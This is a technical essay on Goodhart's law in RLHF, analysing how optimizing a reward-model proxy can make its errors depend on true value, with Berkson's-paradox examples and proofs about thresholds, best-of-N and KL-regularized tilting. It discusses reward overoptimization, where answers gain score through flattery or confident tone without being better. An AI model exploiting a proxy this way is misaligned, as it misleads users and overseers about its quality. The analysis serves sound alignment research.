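# How Optimizing a Proxy Makes Its Errors Depend on True Value

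## The proxy model and the independence assumption

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary economics, and machine-learning researchers now use the name for a failure in which training raises a measurable score while what the score was meant to measure lags behind or falls. In recent years, several groups have formalized the adage in theorems. Many of these start from the same simple model, in which the score is the sum of what the designer wants and an error, and some assume that the two parts are statistically independent. This assumption is less clear than it looks, because optimizing the sum can itself make the two parts dependent.

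### A score as value plus error

The usual example of a proxy comes from training chatbots. People cannot grade every answer a language model writes during training, so developers ask them to judge a sample and fit a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model is an imperfect proxy for human preferences, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how optimizing its score too far can hurt performance by the standard the reward model stands in for.

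Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. Write V for the true value of an answer, meaning how good it is by the standard the designer cares about, and U for the proxy score, the number the reward model assigns. The error is the difference, X = U − V. An answer that deserves a 2 and scores a 5, perhaps because it is long and sounds sure of itself, has an error of 3. Rearranging gives

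U = V + X.

That equation has no empirical content, since any two quantities on a common scale have a difference, and we can rescale a reward model that uses other units. The content comes from assumptions about how V and X vary from answer to answer, and stating those assumptions requires probabilities.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible string of text and generates text by sampling from this distribution, which is called a policy. The policy before reward training is the base distribution, π₀, and the policy after it is the optimized policy, π. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses the same setup, with a space of possible question-answer pairs, a probability distribution over that space, and a true and a proxy objective.

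The usual measure of how far training has moved the policy is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. In words, it is the average log-ratio of optimized to base probability, taken over the answers the optimized policy gives. It is zero when the two policies agree. If the optimized policy always gives one particular answer that the base model gives one time in a thousand, the divergence is log 1000, about 6.9. RLHF commonly maximizes the average score minus β times this divergence, where β sets the price of moving. The hope is that a policy close to the base model stays among answers the reward model can judge.

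The last definition concerns extreme values. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Formally, e^(sx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity for every s > 0. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the normal distribution. Of the normal draws that land at least 4 standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1 in 100 reach 5. If instead the chance of exceeding x falls like 1/x³, about half of the draws that pass 4 also pass 5. Most of the theorems depend on this slower decline in probability.

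### Independent under which distribution?

V and X are independent if learning the true value of a sampled answer gives no information about its error. Whether this holds depends on the policy that produces the answers. As long as the reward model and the standard stay fixed, a given answer has the same true value and the same error under any policy, but the policy determines how often each combination of V and X occurs.

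Suppose an answer is either correct (V = 1) or wrong (V = 0), and either plain (X = 0) or flattering (X = 1). If the base model produces all four combinations equally often, V and X are independent. Now suppose an instruction to be charming when unsure makes the model give correct, plain answers half the time and wrong, flattering ones the other half. Each answer has the same value and error as before, but V and X are now perfectly negatively correlated. A claim that a reward model's errors are independent of true value is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the distribution of answers, just as an average height is incomplete without a population.

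Whether tails are heavy likewise depends on the distribution the text is drawn from. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined the scores that one open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, gives to two sets of text. On 16,000 sequences sampled from a Llama chat model, the scores looked roughly normal and hence light-tailed. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the evidence was ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. They reasonably gave more weight to the Llama result because a chat model is a more realistic base policy than one that produces random tokens.

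### What Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove

Their paper is about whether a KL penalty protects true value when the score contains errors. Only three of its six theorems require the independence assumption.

| Theorem | Form of optimization | Tails | Independence of V and X | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any change of distribution with small KL divergence | Score heavy-tailed | Not needed | The average score can rise as far as one likes at almost no KL cost |
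| 2 | Any change of distribution with limited KL divergence | Quantity light-tailed | Not needed | Its average stays bounded, and returns to the base average as KL goes to zero |
| 3 | A language-model policy with small KL divergence | Score heavy-tailed | Not needed | Theorem 1 holds for models that write token by token |
| 4 | The exact optimum of score minus β times KL, as β goes to zero | Both light-tailed, V unbounded | Needed | Average true value grows without limit |
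| 5 | Keeping only outputs that score above a threshold, as the threshold rises | X heavy-tailed, V's tail lighter by a sufficient margin | Needed | Average true value returns to its base level |
| 6 | Keeping only outputs that score above a threshold, as the threshold rises | X's tail thinner than any exponential, V without upper limit | Needed | Average true value grows without limit |

The proof of Theorem 1 reweights the distribution so that scores above a very high threshold t have a total probability of c/t, for some constant c. Since each of these scores is at least t, this adds roughly c or more to the average. The KL divergence is about c/t times the log of the factor by which the tail probability has grown. When the tail is heavy, that log grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases. This holds for any c, so the average can rise by any amount with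 very little divergence. For example, suppose the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³ for x above 1, and c is 10. With t at a thousand, the average score rises by about 15 for a KL divergence of 0.15. With t at a million, it still rises by about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003.

If the score is heavy-tailed and true value is light-tailed, Theorem 3 implies that some policies have an enormous average score and almost no KL divergence from the base model. By Theorem 2, those same policies can be only slightly better than the base model in true value. In this outcome, called catastrophic Goodhart, the proxy score grows without limit while true value stays at its base level. According to the discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the forum post from which the paper grew, the term echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one, and does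 not refer to a global disaster.

These results show that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues do not think ordinary RLHF must end up at one. They consider it more likely that score and KL divergence both grow, in which case true value could grow too. The weakness seems to lie partly in KL divergence itself. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) restates the heavy-tail result and replaces KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large probability ratios more heavily. Under a condition on the tails, a fixed limit on this divergence also limits how much the score can be inflated.

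Theorems 1 to 3 each concern one quantity at a time, so they need only that quantity's distribution. Theorems 4 to 6 also need independence, because they concern what happens to V when the optimizer has access only to V + X, and that depends on how V and X are jointly distributed. (The formal statement of Theorem 4 omits independence, but the paper's text makes clear that the theorem requires it.) Independence is the simplest assumption about the joint distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also assumed that error and goal are independent, and reached a parallel conclusion, that the tail of the error determines whether over-optimization is harmful.

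### The case for independence, and its weakness

One of the post's two authors gave a rough argument for the assumption in reply to a sceptical reader. In the example, an overseer rates plans for making AI safe. Some features raise a plan's rating because they make the plan better, such as a working solution to one of the technical problems. Others raise the rating without improving the plan, such as sophisticated vocabulary or an optimistic tone. If the two kinds of feature occur independently and their effects add up, then V and X are independent. The author offered this as a reasonable toy model but conceded that real cases probably violate it.

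Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that independence "seems to be violated in practice". The earlier post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives a concrete reason. More complicated plans tend to have larger effects on the world, so their true value V varies more, and they are harder to evaluate, so the error X varies more too. V and X could then be uncorrelated but still dependent, because a plan with an extreme value of one is more likely to have an extreme value of the other. High true value can also go with small error. For example, a formal proof may be both excellent and easy to check.

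There is also indirect evidence against independence. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared light-tailed, which suggests that their errors are light-tailed too. If those errors were also independent of true value, then by Theorem 4 harder optimization should keep increasing true value. But Gao and colleagues had found that true performance declined under heavy optimization. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and value explains the mismatch. This explanation isn't established, because they also allow that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models, or that the reward models in the earlier experiments might have had heavy-tailed errors.

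Independence can't be replaced by the weaker assumption that the proxy is unbiased, meaning that the error averages zero at every level of true value. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample. Suppose V follows a standard normal distribution, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and zero everywhere else. This proxy is unbiased, and it measures the best answers perfectly. An answer that scores above 20 has either a true value more than 20 standard deviations above the mean, or a mediocre true value and an error about 10 of its own standard deviations above zero. The second case is rare but far more common than the first, so almost all the selected answers are mediocre. If the error were instead independent of V, with variance 4 everywhere, the proxy would measure the best answers less accurately, but selection would give better results, because each extra unit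 of score would add a fifth of a unit of true value on average, without limit.

The paper gives the limit of average true value in this example as 0, but the calculation gives 1. Among mediocre answers, those with V near 1 need the smallest error to clear the bar, and that advantage grows as the bar rises. The counterexample still works, because unbiasedness would have had to make average true value grow without limit.

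Independence between V and X also guarantees that the selected answers are on average at least as good as the base model's, because a higher true value can only improve an answer's chance of passing a threshold. Without independence, the selected answers can be worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption and studies two cases under the same threshold model. When value and error are jointly normal and value has the larger variance, true value still rises with the threshold, but at a different rate than under independence. In the other case, true value is exponentially distributed with an average of 1, and the heavy-tailed error tends to be large where true value is small. Raising the threshold then drives average true value down to 0, its minimum. By Theorem 5, an independent error with the same tail would have left it at 1.

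### The distribution nobody named

All these assumptions concern how V and X are related under a particular distribution. In a review of the forum post, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that the post assumes V and X are independent under an implicit distribution over possible solutions, but never discusses what that distribution means. Kosoy guessed that it represents some kind of inductive bias, such as a preference for simple solutions. Kosoy also called independence implausible for other reasons, mainly that proxies behave differently in unfamiliar domains.

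The later paper gives a partial answer. In Theorem 4, the KL penalty measures distance from the base policy, so it is natural to assume that V and X are independent under that policy. Theorems 5 and 6 are stated only in terms of two random variables, but one can read them the same way, with the threshold applied to the base model's outputs.

Training is meant to move a model away from its base distribution. Even if V and X are independent in that distribution, there is good reason to doubt that they remain so after optimization, because selecting on a sum can make its parts dependent among the selected items, an effect known as Berkson's paradox. But a theorem can assume independence in the base distribution and derive what follows from training without requiring independence afterward. A strong correlation between V and X in a trained model's answers is therefore not enough to show that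 Theorem 4 doesn't apply to the model.

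## How selecting on a score makes independent quantities dependent

### Berkson's hospital

In the 1940s, some doctors removed the gall bladder to treat diabetes because they believed that gall-bladder disease and diabetes were related. Joseph Berkson doubted that hospital records could show this. In *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, Berkson (1946) imagined a population in which the two diseases were unrelated and calculated how they would appear among hospital patients. Each disease gives people a reason to enter hospital, which is enough to make the two look related among patients.

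Downey's *Jumping to Conclusions* reworks the example with simpler numbers. In a population of one million, 1% have diabetes and 3% have cholecystitis (inflammation of the gall bladder), and having one disease does not change the chance of having the other.

| Condition | People in the population | Chance of entering the hospital sample | Expected number in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both diseases | 300 | 9.75% | 29 |
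| Diabetes only | 9,700 | 5% | 485 |
| Cholecystitis only | 29,700 | 5% | 1,485 |
| Neither | 960,300 | 1% | 9,603 |

In the population, 3% of diabetics have cholecystitis, and so do 3% of everyone else. In the hospital sample, 5.7% of diabetics and 13.4% of the other patients have it. Patients without diabetes are in hospital for some other reason, and cholecystitis is a common one.

Berkson's patients were hypothetical, and Kraus pointed out in *The Use of Hospital Data in Studying the Association Between a Characteristic and a Disease* (1954) that nobody had tested the assumption about admissions behind the example. According to the Catalog of Bias entry *Collider bias*, David Sackett analysed 257 real hospital patients in 1979 and found that the odds of respiratory disease were about four times as high in patients with locomotor disease as in those without. The entry gives this as a clear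 example of an association distorted by selection, even though it seemed plausible that people who move less might develop breathing problems.

### Colliders and explaining away

Statisticians call a variable a collider when two other variables both influence it, because the two arrows meet there in a causal diagram. Hospital admission is a collider for diabetes and cholecystitis. *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) argues that many biases with separate names in epidemiology arise when researchers restrict their data according to a common effect of two variables (or of their causes). Restricting the data by a consequence of that common effect can also create bias. If a gene and smoking both cause heart disease, they become associated among people with heart disease, and also among people who take a drug prescribed for it.

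The reasoning behind the association is called explaining away. Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2018) illustrate it in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* with a party after which some guests develop a fever, either from tainted sandwiches or from a flu they already had. Eating the sandwiches and having the flu are unrelated. But a feverish guest who did not eat the sandwiches must have had the flu, and there is much less reason to suspect the flu in one who did.

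A proxy score is a collider too. Because U = V + X, raising either the true value or the error raises the score. Someone who looks only at high-scoring answers is like a doctor who sees only feverish guests. A large error can explain a high score without a high true value.

Explaining away suggests that the induced dependence should always be negative, yet Sackett's association was positive. The direction depends on how the two causes combine. For two yes-or-no traits that are independent in the population, Nguyen and colleagues show that selection multiplies the odds ratio between them, which starts at 1, by

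(p₀₀ · p₁₁) / (p₁₀ · p₀₁),

where p₁₀ is the chance of selection for someone with the first trait only, p₁₁ the chance for someone with both, and so on. In Downey's hospital this is (0.01 × 0.0975)/(0.05 × 0.05) = 0.39, a negative association. Had the chances been 1% with neither disease, 2% with one and 10% with both, the ratio would have been 2.5 and the association positive.

When the ratio is exactly 1, each trait multiplies the chance of selection by a fixed factor, whatever the other trait is, and the traits stay independent even though both affect selection. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues extended this from yes-or-no outcomes to counts and continuous quantities in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* (2025). They write the logarithm of the selection probability as a term for each variable plus an interaction term. In the standard regression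 models for these outcomes, the distortion of the regression coefficient is proportional to the interaction, so it is zero when there is no interaction. Whether optimizing U makes V and X dependent, and in which direction, therefore depends on the selection rule as well as on U being a collider.

### Two dice

The simplest rule is threshold selection, which keeps only scores above a cutoff. Two fair dice are enough to show its effect. Let the first die be the true value V and the second the error X, so that the total is the proxy score U. Over all 36 outcomes the dice are independent, and each averages 3.5. Now keep only totals of 9 or more. Ten outcomes remain, all equally likely:

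| True value V | Errors X that bring the total to 9 or more | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 5, 6 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 4, 5, 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4.5 |

An output with a true value of 3 passes only with the largest possible error, while one with a true value of 6 can pass with an error of 3. Among the outputs that pass, the average error falls by half a point for each extra point of true value.

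To find the correlation, note that V takes the values 3, 4, 5 and 6 in one, two, three and four of the ten outcomes. Its average is therefore (3 + 8 + 15 + 24)/10 = 5, and its variance works out to 1. By symmetry the same holds for X. The product VX averages 24.5, so

Cov(V, X) = 24.5 − 5 × 5 = −0.5,

and dividing by the variance of 1 gives a correlation of −0.5.

Selection raised the average score from 7 to 10, and true value and error each contributed 1.5 of the 3 points. Even the outputs with the highest true value have inflated scores, because their error averages 4.5, compared with 3.5 for an unselected die.

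### Why a hard threshold never gives positive dependence

The dice example generalizes. If V and X are independent before selection, keeping only scores above a threshold either makes them negatively dependent or leaves them independent, whatever their distributions.

Let f be the probability density of V and g that of X under the base distribution. Independence means that the joint density is f(v)g(x). After selection at a threshold t, the joint density is

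f(v)g(x) / P(U > t) wherever v + x > t, and zero elsewhere.

The formula still contains a product, but the boundary of the region is slanted, so the range of errors that can survive depends on v. An output of value v passes only if its error exceeds t − v. Hence, for any level a of at least t − v,

P(X > a | V = v, U > t) = P(X > a) / P(X > t − v),

and for any lower a the probability is 1. As v increases, the bar t − v drops, so the denominator grows or stays the same. The chance of an error above any given level can therefore only fall or stay level as true value increases. The same goes for the average error among selected outputs of value v, which we can write m(v).

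If we draw two selected outputs at random, with values v and v′, the product (v − v′)(m(v) − m(v′)) is never positive, because m never increases. Its average is twice the covariance of V and X among the selected outputs, so that covariance, if it exists, is zero or negative.

Selection leaves the value V and the error X independent only when every selected value allows the same errors. Suppose V can be 0, 10 or 11, X can be 0 or 1, and the rule keeps totals of at least 10. Every output with V = 0 fails and every other output passes, whatever its error, so V and X are still independent among the selected outputs. With continuous quantities such as two normal variables, some selected values always allow errors that others rule out, so selection makes the quantities dependent.

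The proof works for any score that never falls when V or X rises, not just a sum, but it requires a hard cutoff. In the hospital with admission chances of 1%, 2% and 10%, each disease raises the chance of admission, yet the diseases are positively associated among admitted patients. The proof doesn't apply there because admission, unlike selection in the dice example, is partly a matter of luck.

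### Thresholds with noise

Chance also affects which answers are selected, for instance when human raters apply a standard inconsistently. Suppose a rule keeps an answer when V + X + noise exceeds t, and the noise is independent of both V and X. Adegbenro (2026), in *What Prediction Markets Can See*, proves a result that covers this case, although the paper is about which events become contracts on the betting platforms Polymarket and Kalshi. In its model, a platform lists an event when the expected fees cover the cost of settling bets. The fees rise with public attention, and the cost falls when the outcome is easy to word and verify. A random shock represents all other influences. Attention and ease of settlement play the roles of V and X.

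The paper's Corollary 1 assumes that the two traits are independent among all events and that the shock has a log-concave density, meaning that the logarithm of the density curves downward everywhere. Normal and logistic shocks both qualify. The two traits are then negatively dependent among listed events, in the strong sense that any increasing function of one has zero or negative covariance with any increasing function of the other. With a log-concave shock, extra attention multiplies an event's chance of being listed by the largest factor when the event is hard to settle. Events that are both hard to settle and obscure are seldom listed.

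Adegbenro also looked for the effect in data on African and Latin American topics. Among 269 listed contracts with recorded trades, those that were easier to settle had lower trading value, after controlling for region and sector. This agrees with the corollary, but trading value is a stand-in for attention, and the proof doesn't rely on these data.

The condition on the noise can't be dropped. Suppose V and X are independent, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the noise makes totals of 0, 1 and 2 pass 1%, 2% and 10% of the time. Among the selected outputs, 83% of those with V = 1 also have X = 1, compared with 67% of those with V = 0. This rule depends only on the total and favours higher totals, yet it produces positive dependence. The sign result for hard thresholds therefore doesn't automatically extend to best-of-N or exponential tilting.

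### The top 1% of a normal score

For normal distributions, a simple formula gives how strong the dependence can become. If V and X are independent standard normal variables under the base distribution, the score U has a variance of 2, and the cutoff for keeping the highest-scoring 1% of outputs is about 3.29.

The calculation is easiest in terms of the sum U = V + X and the difference D = V − X. For two independent normal variables with equal variance, the sum and the difference are themselves independent. Selecting on U therefore leaves D untouched, with a variance of 2, while it squeezes the variance of U. Let k be the fraction of U's variance that survives selection, so that the variance of U among the selected outputs is 2k. Since V = (U + D)/2 and X = (U − D)/2, we have among the selected outputs

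Cov(V, X) = (Var U − Var D)/4 = −(1 − k)/2,

Var V = Var X = (Var U + Var D)/4 = (1 + k)/2.

Dividing the first line by the second gives the correlation:

Corr(V, X) = −(1 − k)/(1 + k).

The same steps give a correlation of √(k/(1 + k)) between V and the score U. Without selection, k is 1, so V and X are uncorrelated and the correlation between V and U is 0.71. If all the selected outputs had exactly the same score, k would be 0 and the correlation between V and X would be −1, because each extra unit of value would mean one unit less of error.

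We still need k, the share of the score's variance that remains after selection. If we keep only the fraction p of a standard normal variable that lies above a cutoff z, the kept values average λ = φ(z)/p, where φ is the normal density, and k = 1 + zλ − λ². For the top 1%, z is 2.326 and λ is 2.665, so k is about 0.097. The average selected score is √2 × 2.665, or about 3.77, and V and X each contribute half of it.

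| Share of outputs kept | Average V (and average X) | k | Correlation of V and X | Correlation of V and U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top 50% | 0.56 | 0.36 | −0.47 | 0.52 |
| Top 10% | 1.24 | 0.17 | −0.71 | 0.38 |
| Top 1% | 1.88 | 0.097 | −0.82 | 0.30 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.38 | 0.068 | −0.87 | 0.25 |

Even mild selection produces much of the dependence. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the outputs takes the correlation from 0 to −0.47, whereas going from the top 1% to the top 0.1% moves it only from −0.82 to −0.87.

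The formula relies on the difference keeping its full variance, which is not true of every distribution. With the dice, k is about 0.17, so the formula gives a correlation of −0.71, but the true correlation is −0.5. The two differ because discarding low totals also removes many outcomes in which the dice differ widely.

The same reasoning works on real data, even when the two quantities are correlated before selection. Downey examined the verbal and mathematics scores of about 1,400 young Americans on the SAT, a college admission test. The two scores had a correlation of 0.73 across the whole group, but −0.33 among the 95 people whose total was at least 1320. Downey's figures imply that this cutoff reduced the variance of the total to 8% of its original value, while the variance of the difference between the two scores rose by only about 6%. If we treat the two sections as equally variable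 and the variance of the difference as unchanged, the method above predicts a correlation of −0.31. At a cutoff of 1200, selection reduced the correlation to nearly zero, so a researcher who saw only those students might conclude that verbal and mathematical skill are unrelated.

### Reading the negative correlation

The correlation of −0.82 between true value and error comes entirely from discarding the lowest-scoring 99% of answers. Threshold selection doesn't change any answer, and the correlation doesn't mean that optimization made the reward model score good answers lower.

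Among selected answers, a large error is correlated with a low true value but doesn't cause it. Suppose a selected answer owes part of its score to flattery that has no effect on its quality. Deleting the flattery would lower the error and the score but leave the true value unchanged. Someone who took the correlation as causal would expect the answer to improve. Downey describes the same temptation to assume causation when playing college volleyball, where the shorter players on the team consistently jumped higher. Height and jumping ability are unrelated in the general population, but short people who couldn't jump high hadn't made the team.

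The average true value also rose, from 0 to 1.88 standard deviations above the base. Both before and after selection, outputs with a score of u have an average true value of u/2, so an extra point of score still corresponds to half a point of value on average. The correlation between V and U falls from 0.71 to 0.30 because the selected outputs have similar scores, so the scores are less useful for distinguishing the better outputs from the worse.

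The strength of the negative correlation is a poor measure of how much the errors reduce the gain from selection. Suppose the error has a variance of 4 instead of 1, and we again keep the top 1%. The calculation for unequal variances gives a correlation of −0.76 between V and X, slightly weaker than before, but the average true value falls to 1.19 and the average error is 4.77. By Theorem 5, heavy-tailed errors can remove the gain in true value altogether.

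## Which optimization methods create dependence and which preserve independence

Threshold selection treats every surviving output alike. Other methods are more gradual and favour an output more the higher it scores. One function can describe them all. Suppose V and X are independent under the base distribution, with densities f and g, and an optimizer multiplies the probability of each output by a factor w(U) that depends only on the output's score. The joint density after optimization is then

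f(v) g(x) w(v + x) / Z,

where the constant Z makes the total probability 1. The function w is the weight function, and optimization of this kind is score-only. Since f(v) and g(x) are already separate factors, V and X stay independent if w(v + x) also splits into a function of v times a function of x.

### The curvature rule

Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

log f(v) + log g(x) + log w(v + x) − log Z.

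Suppose log w(u) = bu + cu²/2. Substituting u = v + x gives terms in v alone, terms in x alone, and the cross term c·v·x. Only the cross term involves both variables, so any new dependence between V and X must come from it. If c is negative, the optimizer favours outputs that combine a high value of one quantity with a low value of the other. If c is positive, it favours outputs where both are high or both are low. If c is zero, it creates no new dependence.

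For other smooth weight functions, the second derivative of log w takes the place of c. Sukeda and Sei (2024), in *Relative local dependence of bivariate copulas*, describe Holland and Wang's standard measure of dependence at a point, which is the mixed second derivative of the log joint density. For the optimized density, this equals (log w)″(v + x). A concave log w therefore makes V and X negatively dependent, a convex one makes them positively dependent, and a linear one leaves them independent.

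The rule also holds for weight functions with jumps or kinks. Take two true values v < v′ and two errors x < x′, and compare

w(v + x) · w(v′ + x′) with w(v + x′) · w(v′ + x).

The scores on the left have the same sum as those on the right but are further apart. When log w is concave, the product is larger for the closer pair, so the optimizer favours the mismatched combinations. *Minimum information dependence modeling* (2022) uses the same kind of inequality, in the opposite direction, to define a strong form of positive dependence.

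Among optimized outputs of true value v, the error has a density proportional to g(x)w(v + x). If log w is concave, raising v shifts this density towards lower errors, so the average error never rises with v. The covariance is then zero or less, by the same argument as for thresholds. Hoeffding's covariance formula, which Saumard and Wellner (2017) restate in *Efron's monotonicity property for measures on R²*, extends this result to any increasing function of V paired with any increasing function of X.

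For yes-or-no traits, the curvature rule reduces to the ratio of selection chances used in the hospital example. Downey's version had a ratio below 1, but Jiang and Ding (2016), in *The Directions of Selection Bias*, point out that Berkson's admission chances had a ratio above 1, which made the unrelated diseases positively associated among hospital patients. The rule also explains why Adegbenro's result needs log-concave noise. A noisy threshold at t keeps an output of score u with probability P(noise > t − u), whose logarithm is concave in u whenever the noise density is log-concave.

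If log w is a straight line, w(u) is a constant times e^(bu), which is exponential tilting. It preserves independence because e^(b(v + x)) = e^(bv) · e^(bx). Conversely, if f and g are positive everywhere and V and X are still independent after optimization, then w(v + x) must equal a function of v times a function of x. The only continuous weight functions that satisfy this are constant multiples of exponentials, so exponential tilting is the only continuous score-only reweighting that preserves independence for every base distribution. Other weight functions can preserve it for particular base distributions, as the threshold did when V could only be 0, 10 or 11.

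| Method | Weight w(u), up to a constant | Shape of log w | Dependence created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold selection | 1 above the cutoff, 0 below | Concave | Negative |
| Best-of-N | F(u)^(N−1), where F(u) is the base probability of scoring at most u | Concave for normal scores and many others | Usually negative |
| Score minus β times KL | exp(u/β) | Straight | None |
| The same, with the score capped at c | exp(min(u, c)/β) | Concave | Negative |
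| The same, with the score squashed by a sigmoid s | exp(s(u)/β) | Convex at low scores, concave at high scores | Positive at low scores, negative at high scores |
| Score minus β times chi-squared divergence | u − a, or 0 if that is negative | Concave where positive | Negative |

### The optimum of RLHF

Exponential tilting matters because it is the exact solution to the usual RLHF objective. Let π\* be the base policy reweighted by exp(U/β) and divided by its normalizing constant Z. For any policy π, the objective is

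E_π[U] − β KL(π‖π₀) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π\*, where the divergence is zero. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives this proof, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same optimum by setting the derivative of the objective to zero. The identity also implies that a policy whose objective is ε below the maximum has a KL divergence of ε/β from π\*.

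If V and X are independent under the base policy, they remain independent under the ideal RLHF policy, however small β is. When both are standard normal, tilting raises each mean by 1/β and leaves both variances at 1 and the correlation at 0.

### A short proof of Theorem 4

Theorem 4 of Kwa and colleagues concerns this optimum as β goes to zero. With independence, the optimized density is

[f(v) e^(v/β) / Z_V] · [g(x) e^(x/β) / Z_X],

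where Z_V and Z_X normalize the two factors. The first factor is the distribution of true value after optimization, and the error has dropped out of it. A designer who could measure true value perfectly, and who optimized V alone at the same β, would get exactly this distribution.

The total KL divergence is the sum of a part for V and a part for X, and the part for X does not raise true value. In the standard normal case with β = 0.53, average true value is 1.88 and the total divergence is 3.55 nats (the unit of KL when logarithms are natural), half of which comes from raising the error. If all 3.55 nats had come from raising V, average true value would have been 2.67.

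To finish the proof, we need average true value to grow without limit when V alone is optimized. Write λ = 1/β and K(λ) = log E₀[e^(λV)], where E₀ is the average under the base distribution. The slope of K at λ is the average of V after tilting. Because K is convex and K(0) = 0, this slope is at least K(λ)/λ. For any level m, the outputs with V ≥ m alone contribute at least e^(λm) · P(V ≥ m) to the average inside the logarithm. Together these facts give

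E[V] ≥ m − β log(1/P(V ≥ m)).

As β goes to zero, the last term vanishes. Since V has no upper limit, we can choose m as large as we like, so E[V] grows without limit. The bound is also useful at a fixed β. If one base answer in a thousand has a true value of at least m, then β = 0.1 guarantees an average true value of at least m − 0.69.

As printed, the theorem omits the independence assumption and is false. For a counterexample, let V be standard normal and X = −2V, so that U = −V. V and X are light-tailed, V is unbounded and U is continuous, as the printed theorem requires, but the average true value at the optimum is −1/β, which falls without limit as β approaches 0. The printed proof never uses independence, and its last step assumes the conclusion, that average true value goes to infinity.

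The theorem also needs thinner tails than the paper's definition of "light-tailed" requires. That definition admits exponential tails, for which the average of e^(X/β) is infinite once β is small enough. Suppose V is standard normal and the chance that the error X exceeds x is e^(−x). A policy can raise the average error to M with a KL divergence of M − 1 − log M, so the objective has no maximum for any β of 1 or less. At β = 1.01 a maximum exists, but the average error there is 101 and the average true value is only 0.99. The proof above therefore assumes that both tails fall faster than every exponential, as normal tails do. For a language model with finitely many possible outputs, an optimal policy always exists, but a few very large errors can still dominate that policy when β is small.

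### Best-of-N

Best-of-N draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. An output with score u wins if the other N − 1 all score lower, which happens with probability F(u)^(N−1). Any of the N draws could win, so w(u) = N·F(u)^(N−1), and the curvature of log w is N − 1 times that of log F. *Linear Estimation of Location and Scale Parameters Using Partial Maxima* (2010) notes that log F is concave whenever the density of the score is log-concave or never increases. The normal density is log-concave, so best-of-N makes V and X negatively dependent when scores are normal.

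The formula for the strength of the correlation carries over from threshold selection. A weight that depends only on V + X leaves the difference V − X untouched in the normal case, so we need only k, the share of the score's variance that survives. The largest of 100 standard normal draws has an average of 2.51 and a variance of 0.184. With k = 0.184, the correlation between V and X is

−(1 − 0.184)/(1 + 0.184) = −0.69.

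Keeping the top 1% gave −0.82. Best-of-100 is milder because, 37% of the time, none of the 100 draws belongs to the top 1%.

Best-of-N creates no dependence when it coincides exactly with exponential tilting. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that this happens if and only if F(u) rises exponentially up to a maximum score. For example, suppose a dart's horizontal and vertical misses are independent standard normal variables, V is minus half the square of the horizontal miss, and X is minus half the square of the vertical miss. The score then depends only on the distance from the centre, and F(u) = e^u for scores up to 0. Keeping the closest of N darts reduces the variance of each miss to 1/N but leaves the two misses, and hence V and X, independent.

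Best-of-N can even produce positive dependence. Suppose −V and −X each follow a gamma distribution with shape 1/4. Most scores are then close to the maximum, with a long tail of low scores, and log F is convex. As N grows, the correlation between V and X approaches 1/9.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar also prove that best-of-N and tilting converge for long outputs, in the sense that the KL divergence between the two optimized distributions, divided by output length, goes to zero. They model text as a Markov chain, in which each step depends on a limited context, and let N grow exponentially with length. This kind of convergence doesn't guarantee that the two methods create the same dependence between V and X. Suppose V and X start as independent normal variables whose variances grow in proportion to length. Their correlation stays at 0 under tilting but approaches −1 under best-of-N. The divergence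 between the two distributions still grows only like the logarithm of the length, so it goes to zero when divided by length.

A hybrid called soft best-of-N draws N outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(U/λ). As λ goes to zero it becomes best-of-N, and as N grows at a fixed λ it approaches tilting, so it can approximate either kind of dependence. According to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), it can come close to the best possible trade-off between score and KL divergence at values of N where ordinary best-of-N falls well short. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tested it on a toy problem and found that a suitable λ reduced the "winner's curse", in which too much of the winning output's score comes from error.

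### Capped rewards and other penalties

Developers often transform a score before optimizing it. In reinforcement learning on Atari games, for example, they usually clip changes in the game score to between −1 and 1. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but warn that it can introduce another misspecification. If a stock-trading agent's rewards were clipped, for instance, gains or losses beyond the clipping limits would have no further effect on its reward.

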